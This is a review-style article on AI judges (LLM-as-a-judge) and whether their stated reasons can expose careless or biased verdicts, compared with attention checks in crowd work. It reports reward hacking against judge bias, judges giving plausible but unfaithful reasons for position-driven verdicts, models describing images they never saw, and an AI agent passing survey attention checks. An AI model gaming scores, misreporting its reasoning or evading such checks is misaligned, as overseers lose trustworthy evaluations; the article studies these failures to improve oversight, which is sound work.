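# Detecting Low-Quality Judgements by AI Raters and Graders by Asking for Reasons

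## AI judges, poor judgements and the request for reasons

An AI judge is an AI system that rates, compares or grades a piece of work. It is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Whoever runs the judge writes a prompt containing the work, the criteria and the answer format. The model returns a score, a label, or a preference for one item over another. Because the criteria are in ordinary language, the same model can mark a chemistry exam or choose between two chatbot replies with only a change of prompt.

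People use AI judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, claimed explainability as a further advantage, since a judge can give reasons with its score and a person can then see why an answer won or lost. These stated reasons, also called justifications or rationales, might also provide a quick check on the judge, because someone without time to mark the work again could still read them and notice that the judge did its job badly. Whether this check can work depends on what counts as a poor judgement and how one expects the reasons to help.

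### Two verdicts with their reasons

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, a user asked how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life and requested three examples. The chatbot LLaMA-13B replied with three near-identical lines about increasing the money supply, while Vicuna-13B wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the judge, preferred Vicuna's reply. Its stated reasons were that LLaMA's reply was repetitive and lacked clear examples, while Vicuna's was relevant and accurate and gave three examples.

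In rubric scoring, a judge assesses one piece of work at a time against each criterion in a list, often with weights. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework for this in which the judge answers MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS to each yes-or-no criterion and must add one or two sentences that cite text from the work. Suppose an exam asks why potassium gives up an electron more easily than sodium, and a student writes: "Potassium's outer electron sits further from the nucleus, so the pull on it is weaker." The student and the verdicts below are invented, but the verdicts follow the framework's format.

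| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the greater distance between outer electron and nucleus | 3 | MET | The student writes that the electron "sits further from the nucleus". |
| Mentions shielding by the inner electrons | 1 | UNMET | The answer gives distance as the only cause. |
| Claims that potassium has the smaller nuclear charge (an error) | −2 | UNMET | The answer makes no claim about nuclear charge. |

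The framework adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, which gives 3/4, or 0.75. If the student had also made the error about nuclear charge, the score would have been (3 − 2)/4, or 0.25.

A judge can give a verdict without reasons. The scoring prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, requires a single whole number from 0 to 100 "with no explanation". A justification request instructs the judge to state reasons before, with or after the verdict. The order matters because a language model writes its output in sequence, and each new piece depends on what is already there. Zheng and colleagues ask for the explanation before the verdict. In the benchmark *CL-bench* (2026), the judge likewise has to write a grading rationale first, then a yes or no for every requirement, then the overall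 score. In the output format of *Autorubric*, the explanation comes after the verdict and so cannot alter it.

### Where the verdicts go

AI judges do much of their grading on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare AI systems. Multiple-choice benchmarks can be graded with an answer key, but MT-bench, a set of 80 questions written by Zheng and colleagues, includes tasks that can't, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii.

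Verdicts also steer training. In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, which learns from earlier preference verdicts how to score new outputs, or it may be an AI judge with a rubric. In the rubric case the reward is a weighted sum over criteria, much as in the chemistry example; *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) sets out the general form. A judge's faults do particular damage here. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

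score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias in an AI judge's scores persists over many answers, while noise tends to cancel out. This allows reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its score by exploiting the bias, for instance by writing longer answers, without improving their quality.

Exams are a third use. Rao and Callison-Burch test their framework on 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had already marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) covers students' solutions to mathematics problems, where the judge has to notice a missing step and decide how much partial credit the rest deserves. Data grading is a less visible use. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes the judge as evaluator, which scores the output of other models,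 from the judge as annotator, which labels other text, perhaps to create a dataset. If the annotator mislabels text, the errors are passed on to anyone who later uses the dataset.

A poor verdict often harms someone other than the judge's operator. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that automated evaluation saves money for those who deploy it, while the people being evaluated bear the risk of bias.

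### Shallow, inconsistent and inattentive judgement

A poor judgement can still produce a correct verdict. A judge that always picks the longer of two answers will be right whenever the longer answer is better, and its accuracy may look respectable until someone starts padding answers. The faults below are therefore faults in how a judge reaches its verdict.

A shallow judgement rests on surface features such as length or formatting instead of the given criteria. To provoke such judgements, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. One answer explained how genetic information passes from DNA to RNA to protein, and the padded version gave each step twice. When GPT-3.5 compared the two answers, it preferred the padded version and called it more detailed and comprehensive.

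A judgement is inconsistent if it changes when something irrelevant changes, or when the judge sees the same item again. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred whichever answer came first, so an order swap (showing the same pair in reverse) reversed the verdict. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) test smaller changes in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They alter the judge's instructions by a typing error, a line break or a synonym and check whether the scores change.

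An inattentive judgement is a verdict given without using the material that the judge had to read. Suppose a student's essay is in an attachment that failed to load, and the judge returns MET, with a confident sentence about the essay's clear structure. Rao and Callison-Burch reserve the verdict CANNOT_ASSESS for situations like this, with missing attachments or garbled text. A subtler example is a judge that grades a twenty-page report from its abstract. "Inattentive" means that the verdict would have been the same if the unread material had been different. The word describes the system's behaviour and makes no claim about its mind, and it does not refer to "attention", the component inside most language models.

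A single verdict can have more than one of these faults, and the absence of one is no evidence against the others. The judge that always picks the longer answer, for example, is perfectly consistent. Choi and colleagues therefore assess stability first, and separately from agreement with human raters. Adding more judges does not solve the problem either. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn that panel members may share training data and stylistic preferences, and so may agree for the same wrong reason.

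### What a justification request can do

Someone who adds "explain your decision" to a judge's prompt may be after any of three things.

One benefit of asking for reasons is a better verdict. If the judge has to write about each criterion before giving its verdict, the verdict depends partly on that text, and the criteria may get more weight than they otherwise would. For mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues go further and instruct the judge to solve the problem itself before it looks for mistakes in the answers. The operator can get this benefit even if nobody reads the reasons.

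Another aim of asking for reasons is to sort verdicts into those to accept and those to review, even though the verdicts themselves may not change. A program could flag reasons that quote nothing from the work, contradict the score, or change from one run to the next. The hope is that good reasons are hard to fake for a judge that has not assessed the work properly. Ba and colleagues screen verdicts without using reasons. They compute a risk score from how uncertain a panel of judges is, how far each judge departs from what the others' verdicts would predict, and how much the verdicts change when the answers swap positions or the rubric changes. Low-risk verdicts can then be accepted automatically, and the rest go to a person. To be worth adding to such a system, stated reasons would have to catch poor judgements that these measures miss, or catch them at lower cost.

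The remaining aim is to give a second reader something to check, whether that reader is a teacher reviewing marks, a student who wants to appeal, or another AI system. *Autorubric* requires an explanation for every verdict, and when several judges disagree, the framework keeps each judge's reasons so that a reviewer can inspect the dispute. However, Rao and Callison-Burch regard a language model's explanations as rationalisations after the fact and not as a replacement for human review.

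Success at one of these aims is weak evidence about the others. Asking for reasons could improve verdicts even if the reasons for good and bad verdicts looked identical, which would make them useless for screening. Reasons given after the verdict cannot improve it, but a teacher might still find the judge's mistake in them within seconds. Each aim also needs its own experiment. Researchers can test whether verdicts improve by comparing accuracy with and without the request. They can test screening by checking whether the reasons behind poor verdicts differ detectably from the rest, and the benefit to a second reader by counting the errors people catch when they have the reasons in front of them.

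### Plausible, correct and faithful reasons

Stated reasons can be plausible, correct or faithful, and these qualities are easy to confuse. Reasons are plausible if they are convincing, correct if their claims about the work are true, and faithful if they describe what actually determined the verdict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between a model's output and its input, which is closer to correctness as defined here.

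GPT-4's reasons for its Federal Reserve verdict are plausible but not wholly correct. GPT-4 called Vicuna's reply accurate, but the reply warned that the central bank's bond purchases may push up interest rates on mortgages and car loans. On the textbook account, the purchases push those rates down. The preference for Vicuna still looks right because the other reply contained so little. A reader who knows some economics can find the false statement by comparing the reasons with the reply.

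Such a comparison would not have exposed the problem with the Japanese etiquette verdicts. When the first answer was shown first, GPT-4 praised it for covering dress code and language. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 praised the other answer for covering forms of address, eye contact and styles of communication. These details are all correct. Both times GPT-4 also wrote that the winner covered a wider range of topics. Those two claims contradict each other, and by a simple count both are false, since each answer lists seven topics. Neither set of reasons mentions the order of the answers, which was the only thing that had changed. A single pair of verdicts cannot rule out a flip by chance, but the merits GPT-4 listed were present in both runs, so they cannot explain the flip. The reasons were probably unfaithful, even though they were mostly correct and would have seemed convincing to someone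 who saw only one verdict.

Reasons can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the real cause of the verdict but saying something false about the work. For example, a judge might misread a student's 0.5 as 5, mark the answer wrong and write that the figure is ten times too large. This kind of failure is easier to catch because anyone checking the reason can find the mistake in it. The mistake with the padded DNA answer was visible in the same way. GPT-3.5 listed the reworded definitions among the answer's merits, so a reader who looked would see that it had given credit for repetition.

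Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, put faithfulness in formal terms. Let X stand for the relevant features of the texts, r for the judge's ranking and e for its explanation. Their condition is

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X).

In other words, once the relevant features are known, the explanation should not help to predict the ranking. If it does, Tapwal and colleagues infer that something other than the evidence had an influence. This condition is stricter than the ordinary definition of faithfulness. If a judge favoured a summary because of its author label and said so, its reasons would be faithful in the ordinary sense, but it would violate the condition because the admission helps to predict the ranking. Tapwal and colleagues also accept that nobody can observe every feature in X, so in practice they test instead whether rankings and explanations stay the same when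 an irrelevant cue, such as a label, changes and the texts do not.

Someone reading a single verdict can therefore see at a glance whether the reasons are plausible and can check with some effort whether they are correct, but has no direct way to tell whether they are faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) also argues that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over faithful ones. If so, we should expect fluent reasons from careful and careless judges alike.

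Stated reasons are also distinct from the reasoning text, or chain of thought, that many current models produce before they answer. Reasoning text is meant to help the model reach its answer, and the operator may never look at it. In *Autorubric*, the operator decides how much "thinking" each judge may do, possibly none, but the judge must always give a short explanation. A judge could weigh one thing in its reasoning text and give another in its explanation. The distinction blurs in the 2023 prompts of Zheng and colleagues, where the few sentences before the verdict are both the model's only written working and its explanation for the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats written explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning as different kinds of explanation. Faithfulness in one does not guarantee faithfulness in the other. For example,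 a judge whose reasoning text mentions an author label may still leave the label out of the reasons it gives the student.

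## Why reasons might expose a careless judge, and why they might not

The idea of screening verdicts by their stated reasons predates AI judges. It comes from crowd work, in which researchers and companies pay strangers online to do short tasks, often for a few cents each. When the fee per task is fixed, a worker earns more per hour by clicking at random than by reading, and if the task asks for an opinion, no single random click looks wrong.

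### The cost argument

After a small group of workers repeatedly gamed a rating task, *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (Kittur, Chi and Suh, 2008) recommended designing tasks so that honest work takes no more effort than a convincing fake. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) applied this rule to the reasons workers gave when judging whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. The paper hypothesized that inventing a plausible reason for a random answer would take at least as much effort as doing the task properly.

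In symbols, let h be the effort of reading the work and reaching a verdict, w the effort of writing down an honest reason, and f the effort of inventing a plausible reason without reading. If the task asks only for a verdict, a worker who clicks at random saves h. If it also asks for a reason, cheating saves

h + w − f.

When f is at least as large as h + w, a worker who cares only about time and money gains nothing by cheating. Some workers will still try something that takes less effort than a plausible reason, such as an empty phrase or the same sentence pasted under every item, but a reviewer can spot those. Kutlu and colleagues also expected the risk of getting caught to discourage cheating, since reasons are fairly easy to check. They thought that asking for reasons might improve the work even if nobody read them.

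This depends on what the reviewer accepts as plausible. A judge can write "The answer is clear and well organised" without reading the answer, and the comment would fit many answers, so f is high only if the reviewer insists on reasons specific to the item.

### The premises applied to an AI judge

The argument holds only if four things are true. Inventing a plausible reason must take effort, and that effort must go into examining the work. Reasons produced with less effort must look different from honest ones. The judge must also respond to incentives, so that it behaves differently when carelessness saves less effort or when it might be checked.

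A language model can write a paragraph of reasons in seconds, whether or not they have any basis, so f and w are both close to zero. Language models have already made one signal of effort among people less reliable. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short coding jobs, and measured how closely each application was tailored to the job post. Before language models came into wide use, one standard deviation more tailoring raised an applicant's chance of getting the job as much as a $26 cut in the asking price. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and effort predicted whether the applicant would complete the job. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have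 taken less effort. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found on the same site that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool arrived. Job applications on one website are quite different from graders' verdicts, but they depended on the same mechanism as the argument about effort, and it failed once text became easy to produce.

Models produce text easily, and they may not need to look at the work to write a plausible reason. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked AI models 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray, without supplying the pictures. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Most did so 90–100% of the time when the prompt included extra instructions that evaluators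 often use. The descriptions were not noticeably different from those written with a real image present. A judge whose attachment failed to load is in much the same position, though the exact rates may not carry over to grading because the researchers tested question answering, on models from 2025.

Missing material is easy to discover by other means, but it is harder to tell when a model has the material and ignores it. *Mirage* includes a small text-only model that learned to answer chest X-ray questions without ever receiving an X-ray. The model beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a model used an image it was given, so it compares each model's answers with and without the image.

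Low-effort substitutes for honest reasons are also harder to spot when the judge is a language model, because it rarely leaves a comment box blank and its response time depends mostly on how much text it writes. A reviewer could look for reasons that contradict the verdict, but this would miss most of the cases in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) where a judge disagreed with the human preference. In that study, twelve AI judges compared pairs of responses and gave reasons, and human annotators then read a sample of the reasons without seeing the responses. When a judge had disagreed with the human preference, the annotators could still work out the judge's verdict from 87% of its reasons, and they read the human preference into only 2%. These verdicts weren't necessarily wrong, since each human preference was one person's choice, which another person might not have shared.

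Incentives work on people who want to save time or keep their pay, but an AI judge gains nothing by skipping an essay it is supposed to grade. Asadi and colleagues suggest a rough equivalent in training: a model that can get the right answer from prior knowledge may learn to ignore the image it is asked about. By the time such a model serves as a judge, it has already learned the shortcut, and asking for reasons doesn't make the shortcut less rewarding. An operator could say in the prompt that someone will check the reasons, but it would take an experiment to find out whether the warning changes any verdicts.

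The argument about effort therefore gives little reason to expect that asking an AI judge for reasons will deter it from careless work. The reasons could still expose such work, because those given for bad verdicts might differ from the rest in some unplanned way that a screen could use.

### Screening as a detection problem

A screen is a rule for flagging verdicts that someone should review. Its hit rate, H, is the share of bad verdicts that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good verdicts that it flags by mistake. The reviewer who works through the flags experiences something else, the share of flagged verdicts that are really bad. This also depends on the base rate b, the proportion of all verdicts that are bad:

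share of flags that are right = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F).

Suppose 100 verdicts in a batch of 1,000 are bad, and a screen flags 60% of the bad verdicts and 10% of the good ones. It flags 60 bad verdicts and 90 good ones, so 40% of its flags are right. Now suppose the judge writes fluent reasons for nearly everything, and the screen catches only 12% of the bad verdicts. It then flags 12 bad verdicts and the same 90 good ones, so about 12% of its flags are right. A reviewer who picked 102 verdicts at random would expect to find about 10 bad ones.

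| Invented batch of 1,000 | Bad verdicts flagged | Good verdicts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Bad verdicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% bad, hit rate 60% | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 40% | 40 |
| 10% bad, hit rate 12% | 12 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 12% | 88 |
| 2% bad, hit rate 60% | 12 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 11% | 8 |

The last row has nearly the same share of right flags as the row above it, but the screen is far better. With 2% of verdicts bad, a reviewer picking at random would have to read about 600 verdicts to find 12 bad ones, while a reviewer using the screen would find them by reading the 110 it flagged. A report that "only 11% of flags were right" therefore means little without the base rate. A screen's quality depends on how far H exceeds F. If the two are equal, the flags are no better than a random pick at any base rate.

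The unflagged verdicts also matter if the operator plans to accept them automatically. In the first row, 40 of the 850 accepted verdicts are bad, or 4.7%. In the second row, 88 of 898 are bad, or 9.8%, which is barely better than having no screen.

Plausible explanations can lower a hit rate, though usually not by as much as in the invented example. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports tests on 14 AI judges that had to accept or reject candidate answers. The judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when a plain explanation supported them than when they stood alone, and 12.5 points less often when the explanation was written to persuade. Even among answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted 36–39% when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added explanation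 offered no support.

The explanations in that study defended answers, and the readers were AI systems. But someone who reviews an AI judge by reading its reasons has a similar task and may be swayed in the same way. Reviewers might also catch fewer bad judgements because they are more lenient in general, in which case they would wrongly flag fewer good ones too, so a study of reviewers has to measure both rates.

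### The objection from self-report

Using reasons to expose a careless judge assumes that a judge which did the work can say why it reached its verdict. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) questioned whether people can do this. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position might have played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

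Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a judgement by asking themselves what could plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. Another of their experiments supports this. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage did not detectably change the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. The other students, who were shown the passage afterwards, predicted nearly the same effect as the first group had reported. They could therefore have guessed most of what the first group said.

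A language model is well equipped to guess in this way, because its training text is full of people explaining what makes an essay or an answer good. It could give plausible reasons for a verdict no matter what had produced that verdict. GPT-4 did something like this when it judged answers on Japanese etiquette. It chose whichever answer came first and praised that answer's coverage. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) draws the same parallel between Nisbett and Wilson's subjects and AI feedback. It also discusses choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made with reasons that match genuine ones in length and timing.

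Nisbett and Wilson allowed that some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a person who named another cause might have been right, since a judgement can have several. They also expected self-reports to be accurate when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause of the response. This is not much help with screening, which has to find verdicts caused by length, order or an author label. An AI judge's reasons may well be accurate when a factual error decided the verdict and inaccurate in those cases.

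*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This may answer the sceptics, but the operator of an AI judge needs to know the causes. If an answer's position decided the verdict, an accurate account of the deliberation that followed would not reveal the fault.

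### Reasons that are useful without being faithful

Reasons can help identify bad verdicts even when they don't reflect how the judge reached its verdict. They only need some feature that is more common in reasons for bad verdicts than in reasons for good ones. For example, a judge defending a wrong verdict may have less evidence to cite, and so write vaguer reasons or dwell on minor points.

Mikhailov and colleagues found a difference of roughly this kind. They measured how much of the human annotators' reasoning the judges' reasons covered, using a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. The judges' reasons covered 36–39% of the human reasoning when the verdict matched the human preference and 21–23% when it did not. Part of this gap is expected because an argument for answer A will seldom repeat someone's reasons for preferring B. An operator could not use coverage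 as a screen, because anyone who has human reasons for an item already has a human verdict on it. The result makes it more plausible that the content of reasons varies with the quality of the judgement, but a screen needs a feature that the operator can measure without knowing the answer.

Excerpts are a more practical option. Kutlu and colleagues asked for passages copied from the web page instead of free text because a program can check them by comparing the words. With an AI judge, the check works because copying a passage requires having the text, and no longer because it takes effort. A model can easily invent an opinion of an essay it never received, but it could reproduce a specific sentence from that essay only by luck.

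In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), an AI assistant retrieved three passages about building costs and replied that they did not allow it to determine the price of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the reply and quoted a range of $100–$300 per square foot from one of them. A reviewer can confirm that complaint in seconds. Kumar and colleagues also numbered the sentences of the source material and required a citation for every complaint, and false positives fell from 3.36 to 2.88. They made both changes at once, so the citation requirement may not account for all of this modest improvement.

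A genuine excerpt is good evidence that the judge had the text, but the judge may still have based its verdict on something else. A judge that favours longer answers can pick the longer one and then quote a good sentence from it. GPT-4's reasons about Japanese etiquette cited real merits of each answer and would probably have passed a check for genuine excerpts. An excerpt also cannot show that something is missing. The invented chemistry answer, for example, lost a mark because it did not mention shielding.

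### What the evidence would have to show

Studies of people can show whether careless workers give themselves away in their reasons, and whether asking for reasons makes them work better. If they improve because they try harder or fear having their work rejected, there is little reason to expect the same from an AI judge. A benefit that comes from the reasons themselves, such as excerpts that a second worker can check, is more likely to carry over.

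If asking an AI judge for reasons made it more accurate, that would not show whether the reasons help people spot careless verdicts. Experiments are more informative when the researcher knows what moved the verdict because they added an irrelevant cue, such as an author label. To expose the cue's influence, the reasons would have to mention it or change in a way that someone who saw only one version could notice. Researchers can also tell a judge that it gave the opposite verdict. If it defends that verdict as convincingly as its own, its reasons carry little information about how it reached either.

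Comparisons with expert reasons or known outcomes need to measure both the share of wrong verdicts that some feature of the reasons flags (the hit rate) and the share of right verdicts it flags (the false-alarm rate). The hit rate would have to be clearly higher than the false-alarm rate on items not used to choose the feature. Human reviewers who see the reasons should be compared with reviewers who see only the work and the verdict. If the reasons help, the first group should overturn more of the wrong verdicts without a matching rise in the right verdicts they overturn.

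Consistency tests are an alternative to asking for reasons. Swapping the order of the two answers takes only one extra verdict, and would have exposed the problem with the etiquette comparison. But it doesn't expose a judge that always prefers the longer answer, because that judge gives the same verdict in either order. Reasons would be most valuable if they caught errors like this, which persist when the order changes.

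## Attention checks in surveys and crowd work

Random clicking is as hard to spot in an opinion survey as in crowd work, so researchers in both fields use attention checks. They add items with a known right response to test whether respondents are reading, and often drop people who get them wrong.

### The main kinds of check

An instructed-response check is a question that includes the answer respondents should give. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances put four in a survey for *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (2014). One seemed to be about favourite colours, but its instructions were to select both red and green, whatever colours the respondent liked.

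An instructional manipulation check hides an instruction where someone who skims will miss it. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko introduced the idea in *Instructional Manipulation Checks* (2009). Their question had the heading "Sports Participation" and a list of sports to click on, but a block of text told readers to ignore the list and click on the heading. They reported that excluding people who failed the check made real effects easier to detect.

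*The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) used three other checks on 564 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowd-work website. The logic check used statements nobody should dispute, such as "I would rather eat a piece of fruit than a piece of paper". For the honesty check, workers rated statements about their own effort. The time check compared each worker's total time with an estimate based on a reading speed of 200 words per minute and 7.5 seconds per question. The estimate for the shortest version of the survey was 494 seconds, and workers failed if they took less than 70% of that, or about 346 seconds.

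Gold items suit tasks with right and wrong answers. Suppose a worker labels 100 web pages as relevant or irrelevant to a search, and experts have already labelled ten of them. The researcher scores the worker on those ten, and the worker doesn't know which they are. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, someone who clicks at random will pass about 5% of the time, while a conscientious worker who gets 85% of labels right will fail about 18% of the time. Gold items measure accuracy, which depends on skill as well as attention.

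Researchers also screen what people write in text boxes. *Cognitive underpinnings of malevolent creativity* checked responses for nonsense, text pasted from the internet and failure to follow directions. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* added an open question to catch automatic replies such as "have a good day". According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, the best practice until recently was to ask participants to justify their answers in their own words.

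### Verifiable questions in a rating task

Kittur, Chi and Suh tested whether adding questions with checkable answers would improve the work itself. They paid MTurk workers five cents to rate the quality of a Wikipedia article and compared the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators. In the first version of the task, workers rated the article and suggested improvements. In the second, a new group first had to count the article's references, images and sections and give four to six keywords summarising it. Both groups rated the same 14 articles.

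| | Ratings and a comment | Verifiable questions, then ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 58 | 124 |
| Ratings | 210 | 277 |
| Unusable text answers | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The fall in unusable text is hard to interpret because the first figure is for suggested improvements and the second is for keywords, which are easier to supply. The rise in the correlation is based on only 14 articles, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Workers clearly spent longer on the second version, though some of the extra time must have gone into counting.

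The experiment also doesn't show why the questions helped, if they did. They may have driven away people who wanted quick money, or made willing workers look at the features that matter. Kittur and colleagues chose the questions partly because Wikipedia experts consider such features when assessing articles. Only the second explanation gives much reason to expect similar questions to improve AI judgements, since AI judges don't work for pay.

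A worker can answer any of these questions and then skip the real task. For example, someone can count the pictures in an article without reading it, then rate it at random. This problem is worse when the check is unrelated to the task. A respondent who selects red and green has read the colour question, but may not have read the survey's news article. Asking for keywords is a better check because it requires some understanding of the article, but a worker could still supply good keywords without considering whether the article is neutral.

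### How well the checks measure attention

If each check measured attention well, people who passed one would nearly always pass the others. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) examines how closely the results of the four checks used by Berinsky and colleagues agreed. Pass rates ranged from 69% to 81%, and correlations between pairs of checks ranged from 0.41 to 0.47. The colour check and a check about current feelings each had an 81% pass rate, and their correlation was 0.44, which implies that about 45% of the people who failed one passed the other.

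Saravanos and colleagues found still weaker correlations between their three checks, from 0.13 to 0.31. They had recruited workers with some of the best records on MTurk and paid them over $22 an hour, yet 126 of the 564 (22.3%) failed at least one check. That figure probably overstates the carelessness, because 94 of the 126 failed the honesty check, which required workers to choose "strongly agree" for both statements. Workers who merely agreed that they had paid enough attention therefore failed, and careless workers could pass by lying. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life* asked participants outright whether their data should be included, and nobody said no.

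Nakamura and Imai point out that attention checks make errors in both directions. Inattentive people can pass by chance, and attentive people can fail because they misread the instructions or click on the wrong option. Dropping everyone who fails will therefore remove some careful respondents and keep some careless ones.

Their framework treats each check as an error-prone measurement of something that nobody can observe directly. Let q be the share of respondents who are attentive, a the probability that an attentive respondent passes a particular check, and b the probability that an inattentive one does. Then

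pass rate = qa + (1 − q)b.

One pass rate cannot reveal three unknowns. A second check adds information because attentive people tend to pass both. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, the covariance between them (a measure of how far passes on one go with passes on the other) is

(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂) × q(1 − q).

Weak agreement can therefore mean that the checks barely distinguish attentive people from inattentive ones, or that nearly everyone is attentive or nearly everyone is inattentive. The results of two checks aren't enough to determine both how many respondents are attentive and how well the checks identify them. Suppose each check has a pass rate of about 80% and the two correlate at about 0.43. These figures would result if 80% of respondents were attentive, and attentive people passed each check 93% of the time and inattentive people 27%. They would also result if 70% were attentive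 and the probabilities were 97% and 40%.

Three checks give seven observable figures: the three pass rates, the share of people who pass each pair of checks, and the share who pass all three. There are also seven unknowns (q, and a separate a and b for each check), so a researcher can solve for them. This may take a large sample, because different populations can produce similar results. If a third check of the same quality were added to the example, about 65% of the first population and 66% of the second would pass all three.

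The solution also requires the checks' errors to be independent after accounting for attentiveness and known characteristics such as age. They would not be independent if, for example, some attentive people failed several checks of the same type because they found long instructions confusing.

Nakamura and Imai applied the method to an experiment in the survey by Berinsky and colleagues. Respondents read one of two versions of an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally at a university, one stressing public safety and the other free speech, and then said whether the university should allow it. The table shows how much lower support was among those who read the public-safety version.

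| Respondents | Estimated effect on support (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 376 | −35.9 | −45.1 to −26.7 |
| Passed the check just before the experiment | −41.1 | −52.5 to −29.6 |
| Passed all four checks | −39.7 | −52.4 to −27.0 |
| Attentive respondents, as estimated by the framework | −47.9 | −61.6 to −34.2 |

The estimate in the last row is larger, as expected if some inattentive people passed the checks and diluted the effect. But the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the method assumes that the article had no average effect on inattentive readers.

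In the other example, an experiment on spotting false news, only 65.6% of the people who received a set of tips answered all three comprehension questions correctly at the first attempt, but the framework's estimate of the share who had taken in the tips was 83.6%. Requiring three correct answers would therefore have failed many people who had taken in the tips. However, the framework corrects estimates for a whole group, so a researcher still can't be sure whether a particular respondent was paying attention.

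### When the respondent uses AI

Researchers designed attention checks for bored or hurried people, but some crowd workers now hand their work to language models. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 MTurk workers to summarise abstracts of research papers, and estimated that 33–46% of them had used a language model. They based this estimate on recorded keystrokes and a program trained to recognise AI-written summaries. The sample was small, and the rate may be lower for tasks less suited to language models than summarising.

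A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the rate of LLM use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use LLMs and making them less convenient to use cut the rate by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, so a reviewer looking for poor text would have accepted them.

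A colleague of Janet Xu, who studies organisations at Stanford Graduate School of Business, became suspicious of some open-ended survey answers because they were longer than usual, had fewer typing errors and were oddly nice, according to the school. A reviewer would once have taken the length and careful typing as signs of effort.

An AI agent, a program that can operate a website by itself, can complete a whole survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one to test the standard defences. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials and gave coherent answers throughout.

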